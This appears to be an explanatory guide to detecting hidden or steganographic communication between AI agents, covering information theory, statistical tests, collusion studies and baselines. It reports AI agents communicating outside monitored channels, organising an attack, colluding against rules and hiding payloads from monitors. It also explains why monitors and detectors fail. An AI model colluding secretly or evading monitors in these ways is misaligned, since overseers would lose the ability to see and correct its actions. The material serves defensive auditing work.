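# Detecting hidden structured communication between AI systems that looks like noise

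## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Detecting hidden communication between AI systems means deciding whether their output carries information that a human reader cannot see. A system may pass this output to another system or write it for its own later use. Most of the tools come from information theory and from steganalysis, the practice of finding messages hidden in ordinary-looking pictures or text.

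An auditor, which may be a person or a monitoring program, has a log of messages between two AI agents. These agents are programs built on a language model that act on their own over many steps. Most of the log is plain English, but part of it is an unreadable mix of clipped fragments, runs of symbols, and words in no sensible order. The auditor has to determine whether the agents are using the unreadable part to communicate.

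Such a log has three possible explanations. First, the agents may be using a code that the auditor can't read, without trying to hide that a message exists. This code could be a foreign language or the slang that agents sometimes invent while working together. Second, one agent (the sender) may have placed hidden information (a payload) inside text that reads normally to everyone except the other agent (the receiver). In that case, the odd-looking passages may be a distraction, and the auditor should worry about the normal-looking English. Third, there may be no message. Output from a model stuck in a loop, or a damaged file, can look very much like a cipher to someone who expects to find one.

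Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. Steganalysis aims to detect the hidden message, called the payload, so an auditor who shows that a payload is present has succeeded, even without decoding it.

### The prisoners' problem and secret collusion

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard thought experiment in 1984. Two accomplices in separate prison cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's people carry. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery, but he insists on reading everything. The prisoners accept his terms and look for a way to plan their escape in messages he will read.

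Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traced the prison puzzle to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, where the party hosting a communication channel wanted to be sure that it carried only the agreed data. Simmons called the concealed channel "subliminal" because the host could not detect it even though it was in the open. The puzzle is still the usual introduction to the subject, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) uses it to define a steganographic system.

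*Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, a conference talk, retells the story with AI agents that must solve a task together while an overseer reads their conversation. Encryption alone does not help them, because encrypted text does not look like language and immediately gives them away. So a sender that wants to stay unnoticed has good reason to avoid gibberish, unless gibberish is already normal on that channel. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, made the same point about the one-time pad, a cipher whose output is statistically identical to random bits. It would hide a message perfectly among other random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Overseers of AI systems are more permissive, since agent logs routinely contain session identifiers, checksums and compressed data that nobody examines closely.

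*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) defines collusion between AI agents as coordination that departs from the rules their designer intended. The collusion is secret when the agents coordinate through hidden channels that look like innocuous ones. This might happen if training rewards an agent for a primary goal and penalises it when an overseer catches it colluding. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work scores 10, collusion raises the score to 14, and getting caught subtracts 6. Open collusion then scores 8 and secret collusion 14. Secret collusion scores highest whenever collusion helps with the goal and concealment avoids the penalty. Motwani and colleagues stress that the agents need not intend to deceive anyone, because optimising for a badly specified objective is enough. The argument doesn't establish whether agents are able to collude secretly,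 since they must also agree on a code without the overseer noticing.

Some researchers saw the need to read machine-to-machine traffic before language-model agents were common. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed "interpretable machine language" among 29 research directions. They expected people to hand more decisions to AI systems, which would have to communicate with one another to reach shared goals. They compared the problem to business regulation, where forcing companies to keep legible, auditable records makes corruption harder without ending it. Their suggestions included having a person try to read the traffic on rare occasions, with a heavy penalty for the system whenever the person could not, and keeping the machines' language close to human language during training.

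Critch and Krueger also warned that developers who select for messages that people find satisfying may get messages that people only think they understand, and they named steganography as a particular concern. A readability rule addresses the open but unknown code, but it does not address a payload hidden in ordinary text and may even push agents toward using one.

In 2026 the question is practical because agents now work in very large teams. Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI put thousands of them to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In a security incident that July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files outside the monitored channels, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*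 (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The sample messages METR printed are in terse but readable shorthand, so the incident is evidence of unsanctioned communication, not of steganography.

### Entropy, relative entropy and mutual information

Three quantities do most of the work in the tests, and all three are measured in bits.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record each symbol from a source. If symbol x turns up with probability p(x), the formula is

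H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The surprisal of a symbol x is −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the symbol's probability. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by how often each symbol comes up. For this coin it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss because its next toss is harder to guess. High entropy does not imply a message, since a fair coin has the highest entropy a coin can have and its tosses are random.

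Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

Suppose an agent normally ends 90% of its messages with a full stop and 10% without. The steganography literature calls this innocent traffic, which is known to carry no payload, cover. If the agent starts using the full stop to carry hidden bits, and half its messages now end with one, the relative entropy of the cover distribution from the new one is 0.9 × log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per message. It would be zero if the agent's habits had not changed. Relative entropy is not a true distance, because the order of the distributions matters, and swapping them here gives 0.74 bits.

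The auditor can treat 0.53 as the rate at which evidence accumulates. Cachin used a classical result called Stein's lemma to show that, if messages are independent and the auditor holds the false alarm rate fixed, the lowest achievable chance of missing the payload shrinks in the long run by a factor of 2 to the power D per message. With D at 0.53, that factor is about 1.44. When D is zero, the factor is 1, and the auditor learns nothing from any number of messages. A sender can provably reach zero under the right conditions.

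Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, built an example that is worth remembering. An agent reads an incident report and tells another agent which of 16 routes the incident should take. The report also contains a private yes-or-no fact that the routing does not require. Besides the route, each message has one spare binary feature. An honest sender sets that feature by tossing a fair coin. A leaking sender sets it to match the private fact.

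If the private fact is equally likely to be yes or no, its entropy is 1 bit. With the honest sender, a reader who sees the spare feature still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the fact, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. With the leaking sender, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the leaking sender's feature matched the fact only 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the mutual information would be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

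Yet the honest sender's messages and the leaking sender's messages have identical statistics, with the same entropy and zero relative entropy between them. Even an auditor who knows the correct route for every incident cannot use the log to tell the senders apart. To detect the leak, the auditor would need to know which private fact lay behind each message, which the log does not record.

### A test as a choice between two explanations

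Here, a statistical test is a rule for choosing between "innocent" and "payload present". Statisticians call "innocent" the null hypothesis, and the test keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The test can wrongly flag innocent traffic or miss a payload. Cachin framed the warden's problem as a test of this kind.

In the full-stop example, the auditor takes 20 messages, counts how many lack a full stop, and raises the alarm at six or more. An innocent agent that omits the full stop from one message in ten sets off the alarm in about 1.1% of batches. This is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that set off the alarm. An agent using the full stop to carry a payload sets off the alarm in 97.9% of batches. This is the recall, also called power, the share of real cases that set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold to five raises recall to 99.4% but also raises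 the false-positive rate to 4.3%. The auditor can't improve one rate without worsening the other unless more messages come in.

We count missing full stops because the likelihood ratio rises with their number. This ratio is the probability of the observed messages if a payload is present, divided by their probability if the traffic is innocent. Each missing full stop multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each one present multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher recall than one that raises the alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) takes this lemma as its starting point.

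That guarantee holds only if the auditor knows both distributions exactly, which is seldom the case in practice. The auditor can sample innocent traffic, but "payload present" covers every code the agents might have settled on, and each would leave a different trace. Rose and colleagues face a similar problem when they look for collusion in a group without knowing which members are involved, and they know of no single test that is best against all the possibilities. An auditor therefore needs several tests, and a negative result from one is evidence only against the kinds of payload that test could detect.

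Most detectors produce a score rather than a verdict, so someone has to choose how high a score triggers an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate real cases from innocent ones, independent of that choice. It is the chance that the detector scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three logs with a payload score 9, 7 and 4, and three innocent logs score 6, 3 and 2. The log with a payload scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

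Pandey and colleagues also tested a language model that leaked a private bit by choosing among its own candidate replies, which shifts the message statistics slightly. A monitor given the selection rule reached an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 when it pooled 16 messages. Monitors that checked for general anomalies stayed at 0.49 to 0.50, which is about chance.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use. In the toy example, an auditor who tolerates no false alarms must set the threshold above 6, which catches only two of the three real cases. Anyone evaluating a detector should therefore ask for its recall at a stated false-positive rate, not just its AUROC.

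### The order of the checks

An auditor starts with the easiest check, which is whether an ordinary cause, such as a technical fault or a file format, could have produced the strange output. The auditor then collects innocent traffic from the same systems doing the same kind of work, as a baseline for all later measurements. Measuring entropy and compressibility takes seconds and requires only the log. Testing for the statistical structure of a language is just as quick and also requires only the log, but it needs more text. The auditor then checks the readable messages for hidden content (steganalysis), which depends heavily on the quality of the innocent sample.

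The remaining checks require more than a log. To test whether a message changes the receiver's behavior, the auditor must be able to rerun the receiver with an altered message. Checking a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before it answers, requires access to the original trace. Reading activations, the numerical states inside the model, requires access to the model itself, which outside auditors often lack. Motwani and colleagues make the same distinction between a monitor that can only eavesdrop and one that can also inspect each agent's internal state.

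Checks that take little effort come first, partly because they often settle whether a string is hidden communication. For example, a string that turns out to be a compressed image needs no activation probe. These checks also help the auditor decide where to use more demanding ones. But a clean result from them is weak evidence when the concern is a capable sender, so the auditor should keep testing if the stakes are high.

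Stopping early also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who recomputes an ordinary test after each new message and stops at the first alarm will eventually get one by chance. Rose and colleagues describe the classical remedy, Abraham Wald's sequential test. The auditor keeps a running likelihood ratio and raises the alarm only when it reaches 1 divided by the acceptable false-positive rate, which is 100 for a rate of 1%. In the full-stop example, three missing full stops in a row are enough, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. For a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the auditor accepts "innocent" once the ratio falls below 0.05, which takes six ordinary messages in a row. While the ratio is between these two thresholds, the auditor keeps reading.

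Six different tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, can together flag up to 6% of logs that contain no hidden communication. An auditor who expects to run all six should therefore divide the acceptable overall false-positive rate among them before looking at the first result.

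## Sorting unreadable output by its likely cause

Ordinary explanations for an unreadable passage are the easiest to test. With only the log and everyday software, the auditor can sort the output into five groups by likely cause: jargon the agents share, garbled generation, standard encodings or simple ciphers, strings that are supposed to be random, and output that none of these explains.

Before sorting, the auditor should get the original log from the system that recorded it, because copied text can lose characters and screenshots can be fake. In early 2026, screenshots circulated that seemed to show agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, asking for channels that people could not read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a researcher had traced the three most viral screenshots. Two came from people promoting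 messaging products for AI, and the third showed a post that had never existed.

### Five causes and a quick check for each

One message can mix several kinds of unreadable text, so the auditor should split it into passages and sort each one separately. The examples in this table are invented.

| Likely cause | Example | What it looks like | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared jargon | "The pump passed two cold reads." | Real words in mostly normal grammar, used in odd senses. The same phrases recur and spread between agents. | Write a glossary from half of the log and see whether it makes sense of the other half. |
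| Garbled generation | "the valve is the valve is the valve is" | Loops, sudden changes of language, text that stops mid-word, or broken characters such as "Ã©" for "é". | Reopen the file with the right character encoding. Rerun the agent from the same point. Garble usually changes or disappears, while a message tends to come back in some form. |
| Standard encoding or simple cipher | TWVldCBhdCBub29u | Unbroken blocks from a limited alphabet, or words of normal length with the wrong letters. | Run standard decoders and try all 25 alphabet shifts. |
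| String that is supposed to be random | 9f86d081… | A fixed length, in a place where software expects a key, hash or identifier. | Recompute the hash, verify the signature, or find the record of the system that issued the identifier. |
| Unexplained residue | "kel 4 vanto 7 kel 9" | Anything that fails the other checks. | No quick check confirms this. Keep the passage, the messages around it and the receiver's next action. |

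Random-looking strings need careful checking even when they look like a familiar type, such as a hash. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 hash has 64 characters in hexadecimal, and a file containing only the word "test" produces one that starts with 9f86d081. If the auditor recomputes the hash and it matches, the file fully explains the string, and the sender could have influenced it only by choosing the file.

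An identifier is harder to clear because it is meant to be random. The most common type of random identifier, a version 4 UUID, has 122 free bits, enough for about 17 characters of plain text. If the log shows that a software library returned the identifier, the auditor can usually clear it. But if the language model wrote the identifier itself, the format doesn't explain why it chose those characters, and the string belongs in the residue.

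Agents may also have a good reason to add cryptographic signatures. In the July 2026 incident that METR investigated, some agents began signing their messages after others impersonated them, according to *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026). An auditor can verify a signature with the signer's public key. A valid signature explains why the string is there, but it could still carry a hidden payload, since the subliminal channel that Simmons described was inside digital signatures.

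### The Emergence experiment

The best-known recent case of unreadable agent traffic comes from Emergence, a New York company that ran eight simulated towns for 16 days, with ten agents in each. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that the towns had the same rules but different models. Seven towns used a single model each (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth used a mix. The agents had more than 120 tools, real news, weather that matched New York's, a central bank and a reputation system. *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026) suggests that the bank and reputation system gave the agents more occasion to develop words about trust.

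Within days, the researchers could not understand a large share of the messages in some towns. The share approached 55% for Gemini and 50% for GPT, passed 40% for Claude and reached 20% for DeepSeek. It stayed almost the whole time below 5% for Qwen and Mistral. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

The phrase that drew the most attention was "The ledger remembers", which agents used to warn others that the record of their actions would count against them. Agents used it nearly 5,000 times according to Fernández de Lis, and more than 5,000 times according to SmarterArticles. SmarterArticles attributes the phrase to an agent running on a Mistral model, which would mean it came from one of the most readable agents. So a conversation can be easy to follow even when agents use a private phrase heavily.

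Emergence's researchers worked out what several other phrases meant. In the GPT town, "clean null" meant a verified absence of a signal, which the agents treated as evidence (863 uses). Claude agents wrote "name-first" when an agent put its name to a claim to take responsibility for it (1,065 uses). In the mixed town, a "cold read" was an independent check that settled a dispute (1,472 uses).

Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake* and Flann O'Brien. He found a mixture of "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor". People also use all three, so the transcripts fit jargon much better than a cipher.

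A reader with a glossary can understand some of the strangest sentences. One Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Baronchelli explains that "cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the sentence describes a paper that improved with each of three reviews. Knowing the words is not always enough. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Fernández de Lis reports that the researchers could not decipher this sentence, although SmarterArticles points out that demurrage is a real term for a charge on holding an asset and that "ghosted" is ordinary internet English.

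### Was it a secret language?

The published accounts contain no evidence that the agents used their jargon to hide anything, although several reports, including Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), called it a secret language. The agents wrote their messages where the researchers could read them, and nobody told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. Baronchelli, who studies how groups settle on shared words, concluded that the experiment had not shown the agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Fernández de Lis also mentions episodes of deliberate deception, which are a reason to watch the agents closely but do not show that the jargon was part of the deception.

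It is less certain how much of the meaning a reader could recover. The 55% figure covers what reviewers failed to follow, and a glossary might make some of that text readable. But Baronchelli notes that some messages used technical jargon with no clear referent, so even a good glossary might leave part of the text unexplained. Emergence ran each town only once. It also had not released the full transcripts when SmarterArticles examined the case in late September, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis.

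An auditor with a full log can test a glossary. Suppose the log contains four coined phrases. The auditor defines them using the first half of the log, then blanks them out in 20 messages from the second half. A reader who has seen only the glossary fills in the blanks. A reader guessing at random would get about five right, and would get 12 or more right less than once in 1,000 attempts. A high score is good evidence that the phrases have stable meanings that a reader can work out from context, but an agent could still encode something else in when it chooses to use them.

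Shared words are not evidence of a plan either. In Baronchelli's 2006 model, simple agents settled on common names through repeated encounters, with no leader and no view of the whole group. In *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, City St George's reported the same result in four different language models, and also that a small committed group could shift the others toward a new name.

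Time pressure can push agents further from English. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents GlossoGen, a platform for studying this under controlled conditions. In one scenario, a stranger must describe a sick alien's symptoms to a doctor, who sends back instructions while the patient deteriorates. Long messages take up time, so the pair has a reason to abbreviate when the task repeats. Researchers also sometimes ask for this compression. The method in *When LLMs Develop Languages* has agents invent compact notations and keeps those that produce correct answers with less text, whether or not people can read them. A model may use similar shorthand in its reasoning trace. In Eadicicco's *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (2026), Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech says this shorthand would probably look like gibberish to people.

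Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair and co-founder, said that "observability is not the same thing as understandability". Emergence could observe every message but could not understand half of the messages in some towns. Even when a company keeps complete logs, understanding them takes more work, which may be finished too late. A glossary compiled after 16 days would not have helped someone who had to decide on day five whether to stop the agents.

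Messages classified as jargon can still be harmful. The agents in the July incident used plain words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP on their hidden message board, so there was little to decode. Baronchelli describes how those conventions helped them organise an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An auditor who had labelled the messages jargon and stopped reading would have missed the attack.

### Facebook's bots and GibberLink

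The Emergence headlines repeated a story from 2017, when researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) first trained a network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then improved it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a higher score. Each bot had private values for the items, and both scored zero if they recorded different deals. The score included no reward for using English, and when the researchers updated both bots, the language drifted away from human usage. They therefore kept one bot fixed and regularly retrained the other on human dialogues.

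Kahn gives "i i can i i i everything else" as the kind of sentence the 2017 bots produced, and translates it as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." The five-way sorting could easily misclassify this sentence because it looks like the output of a model stuck in a loop. To check, an auditor would compare the number of repeated words with the number of items each bot received. If the two matched over many games, garbled generation would be a poor explanation. Published accounts also suggest that the strings worked. Kahn describes an efficient shorthand, and SmarterArticles reports that the repetitive messages scored well in the negotiations.

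The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) was fairly restrained and said the bots were no sign of an imminent singularity. Other outlets reported that Facebook had shut the bots down, and many suggested it did so out of fear. According to Kahn, the researchers simply changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people.

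The Facebook bots learned their shorthand through training, which changed the networks themselves, so their messages may contain no explanation of it. The Emergence agents ran on finished commercial models and picked up phrases by reading one another's messages. An auditor trying to decode their jargon from the complete log has much of the material the agents learned it from.

GibberLink, which Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built at a hackathon in 2025, is an even simpler case and belongs with the standard encodings. In their demonstration, one voice agent phones a hotel and another answers. Once both establish that they are talking to an AI, they switch from English to electronic chirps. The video unsettled many viewers, but the developers had designed the switch and published the code. The chirps are ordinary text encoded by ggwave, a free program that turns data into sound, and anyone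 running ggwave can decode them.

| Case | Where the code came from | Did the agents hide it? | How to recover the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook bots | Training that rewarded good deals but not English | No evidence of it | Compare the messages with the deals |
| GibberLink | Human developers | No | Run the published decoder |
| Emergence towns | Phrases that spread between agents | No evidence of it | Build a glossary from context, with partial success |

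### Trying to decode the text

Base64 is the encoding an auditor will see most often. It represents any data with 64 common characters, using four characters for every three bytes, so that the data can pass through systems made for text. The table's example, TWVldCBhdCBub29u, decodes to "Meet at noon".

Base64 decoding counts as a success only if the output makes sense, because a decoder will run without error on almost any block of letters and digits of a suitable length. Of the 256 possible byte values, 95 stand for printable English characters, so the chance that 12 random bytes would all be printable is (95/256)¹², or about 1 in 147,000. Random bytes are even less likely to form a readable sentence, so an output like "Meet at noon" is enough to show that the text was base64.

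The decoded data may be a file rather than a sentence. A base64 string that begins with iVBORw0KGgo is almost certainly a PNG image, and one that begins with H4sI is usually a compressed file. If a character is missing, everything after the gap decodes as nonsense, and the auditor should restart decoding from each of the next four characters in turn. The string's entropy can also help identify the encoding.

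An ordinary program should do this decoding. Language models can often read base64 unaided, but they tend to replace damaged passages with plausible words, which can make the decoded text unreliable. A monitoring model may also overlook an encoded string unless asked to decode it.

Simple ciphers replace letters instead. The Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "Help is on the way" becomes "Khos lv rq wkh zdb". CivAI's *Secret Languages of AI* demonstrates two models conversing in this cipher, which they learned from examples on the internet. The cipher has only 25 possible shifts, so a computer can try them all instantly, but a short string can have more than one readable decoding. For example, "vohhs" becomes "sleep" if the shift was 3 and "bunny" if it was 20.

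A general substitution cipher swaps letters according to an arbitrary table. The number of possible tables is 26!, about 4 × 10²⁶, which is far too many to try one by one. Codebreakers use the regularities of language instead, such as the frequency of the letter E. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to estimate the amount of text they need:

letters needed ≈ log₂(number of keys) / (redundancy per letter).

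Identifying one table out of 26! takes about 88 bits. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but in English it carries only about 1.5, so each letter provides about 3.2 bits toward identifying the table. The auditor therefore needs about 28 letters (88 / 3.2). With much less text, several tables may yield readable English, and the auditor cannot tell which is right.

Language models have made harder ciphers practical to attack. In autumn 2026, an engineer named Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded letter from 1809 in six hours, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The letter, which Napoleon had ordered, had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. Amateur and professional codebreakers called AI a turning point. An auditor can now have a language model try to decode a strange passage for very little money.

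The auditor still has to check the model's translation, since a model can produce a convincing translation of nonsense. The model should output the key or rule it used, and a separate program should apply that rule to every character. A stricter check is to give the model only half of the text. If the rule it finds also turns the unseen half into sensible English, the result is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

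### Why a failed decoding proves little

Solving a historical cipher is a poor guide to breaking a modern one. Historical ciphers, designed for use by hand, leave patterns in the text. Good modern encryption leaves no patterns that a codebreaker can use in practice, and agents that can run code can encrypt their messages with it.

The auditor may learn little from a failed decoding. Suppose the auditor initially considers a message and noise equally likely, and expects the decoders to crack 60% of the codes these agents might use and always fail on noise. A failure is then 0.4 times as likely with a message as with noise, and this likelihood ratio lowers the probability of a message from 50% to 29%. If the agents can encrypt, so that the decoders would succeed only 1% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 49.7%.

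The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to decode the output as evidence of an unusually clever code. Decoders always fail on noise, so an auditor should expect even the best model to fail if there was nothing to read. In both versions of the example, the failure made a message slightly less likely.

Some messages also can't be decoded from their content alone. If two agents agreed earlier that "kel" means "start now", no analysis of those three letters can reveal that meaning. The evidence would have to come from the agreement itself or from what the receiver does each time the word appears.

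## Collecting innocent traffic and setting the alarm threshold

Each of the remaining tests gives a number, such as the entropy of a message or a detector's suspicion score. That number means little until the auditor knows what innocent traffic from the same agents would score. An average entropy of 5 bits per character would be unusual for plain English but normal for a log full of base64. So the auditor first needs a sample of innocent traffic, called a baseline, whose individual messages or runs are called controls.

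### Building a matched baseline

The auditor gets the best baseline by running the same agents again with either the motive for secret communication or the partner removed, while keeping the models, prompts, tools, settings and kind of task the same. The auditor might remove the motive by giving the sender no private information to pass on, or remove the partner by replacing the receiver with a fresh copy that has never exchanged messages with the sender. If the suspect traffic differs from this baseline, the motive or the partner is the most likely reason.

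Agents that have already colluded can spoil such a baseline. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. Under the rules, each agent could approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The logs were far too long for the channel, so an agent following the rules always had to reject. But approving usually earned a reward, and the pairs drifted into approving. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it with one change at a time.

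The agents kept colluding after a notice that rewards had stopped, with both approving in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. When Cahyono also replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the copy never approved, but its partner still did in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history. Deleting only part of the memory, such as the past chat or the private reflections, failed to end it in eight of nine cases.

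Cahyono's agents needed no hidden code, but a code stored in memory could persist in the same way. If an auditor switches off an incentive in a running system and records the traffic that follows, that traffic may still contain collusion. Control traffic should come from agents that start with empty memories and, ideally, never had the incentive.

A good baseline also includes innocent behavior that looks suspicious. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some agents secretly push the group toward a chosen option. They added several kinds of control, each meant to expose a detector that reacts to something other than collusion.

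| Control | Wrong thing a detector might react to |
|---|---|
| Agents that coordinate in private for an honest reason | Any private channel or extra instruction |
| Agents that receive the instruction to collude and refuse | The instruction itself |
| Agents that openly prefer the option | Any argument in its favor |
| Committees under open pressure to cut costs | Any push toward the option |

A simple classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883. Against the controls that refused, its AUROC was 0.542, close to chance. With only ordinary agents as controls, it would have looked like a fairly good collusion detector.

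### Baselines from the wrong model or task

The full-stop test from earlier shows how a baseline from another model can fail. It flags only 1.1% of innocent batches from an agent that omits the full stop 10% of the time, but it would flag 58% of innocent batches from a different model that omits the full stop 30% of the time.

Changing the task causes a similar problem. Mohsin and Rahman set a detector's threshold for 1% false positives on one task, then used it on another. They tested both directions between committee discussions and code reviews, and the false-positive rate rose to 2.5% one way and 4.0% the other. The AUROC stayed at 0.966 or higher because the detector still ranked the cases well, so it did not show that the threshold was in the wrong place.

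Even a baseline from the right source can omit harmless patterns that trigger false alarms. Imran (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, trained an image classifier to spot possible alien transmissions in telescope recordings and set its threshold for 1% false positives. On 300 clean recordings, it raised four false alarms (1.3%). Imran then added synthetic radio interference of several shapes. One shape set off the alarm 62.7% of the time, compared with 55% for the signals the classifier was trained to find. The classifier could not tell the two apart because it discarded the recordings made with the telescope pointed away from the star.

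### Pointing the telescope on and off the target

Those discarded recordings are the standard control in radio SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The telescope alternates between pointing at a star and pointing away from it. A transmission from the star should appear only in the on-target recordings, while interference from Earth usually appears in both sets of recordings.

*A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to 26 hours of observations from the Parkes telescope in Australia. The software found 4,172,702 hits (narrow-frequency signals above a set strength). Of these, 5,160 appeared in more than one on-target recording and in no off-target one. Further filtering and inspection by eye left one, which the team named BLC1 (Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1) after the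 search program.

Later searches show the same steep drop. *Breakthrough Listen* (2025) covers 27 planets around other stars, *A Deep SETI Search for Technosignatures in the TRAPPIST-1 System with FAST* (2025) covers one nearby planetary system, and *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) covers an object passing through the solar system.

| Target | Source | Hits | Left for people to inspect | Left after inspection |
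|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | Smith and colleagues | 4,172,702 | 5,160 | 1 (BLC1) |
| 27 exoplanets | *Breakthrough Listen* | 1,954,880 | 14,639 | 0 |
| TRAPPIST-1 | *A Deep SETI Search for Technosignatures in the TRAPPIST-1 System with FAST* | 35,398 | 94 | 0 |
| 3I/ATLAS | *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* | 73,974,799 | 211 | 0 |

BLC1 was the first signal to pass all of Breakthrough Listen's filters at the time, according to MacMahon and Czech (2026) in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*. It lasted for hours, drifted in frequency as a transmitter on a moving planet might, and matched no registered transmitter in the area, but it was interference. In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) worked out how it had passed the filters.

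One weakness was that the off-target recordings, which served as controls, were less sensitive than the on-target ones. The astronomers sharing the telescope wanted to watch the star for flares, so on-target recordings lasted 30 minutes and most off-target ones only five. The telescope was also pointed at bright radio sources for the off-target recordings, which added noise. Together these differences made a steady signal's signal-to-noise ratio about three times lower off target. BLC1's ratio averaged about 18, so a steady source of that strength would have reached only about 6 in the controls, and the software ignored anything below 10. The team therefore searched the off-target recordings again for fainter traces, but found nothing conclusive.

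Researchers identified the source of the BLC1 signal by looking for copies of it. In the same observation, 111 signals at other frequencies drifted at the same rate as BLC1, but the software had already rejected them all because they appeared when the telescope was pointed off target. Of these, 36 had the same distinctive shape as BLC1, and another 27 signals were mirror images of it. The spacing between BLC1 and three of the copies matched a 2 MHz clock oscillator, a common electronic component. BLC1 was a by-product of local electronics, and its strength happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's schedule.

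An auditor of AI agents can apply the same lessons. Control runs should be as long as the suspect runs, and the auditor should alternate the two at irregular times so that no other change coincides with the switches. If a pattern remains after the tests, the auditor should search the controls for weaker or altered copies of it. A phrase that seems to pass only between two suspect agents may also appear, in a slightly different form, in logs from agents that have never communicated with them.

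### When nobody knows which traffic is innocent

Astronomers can point a telescope away from a star and be sure that the recording contains no transmission from it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors can't be this sure that a reasoning trace is benign. Auditors need benign traces as a baseline for detecting hidden content, but to collect them they must first determine which traces have none. Using traces from another model doesn't help much, because normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods.

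This circularity is most serious when the auditor can only collect what a deployed model happens to write. Suppose a detector scores every message with a payload above every innocent one, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of the baseline scores above it. With a clean baseline, the detector catches every payload. If 2% of the baseline messages contain payloads, the threshold falls at the median payload score and the detector catches only half. With 10% contamination, it catches one in ten. An alarm would still be good evidence of a payload, but the absence of an alarm would be much weaker evidence that there was none.

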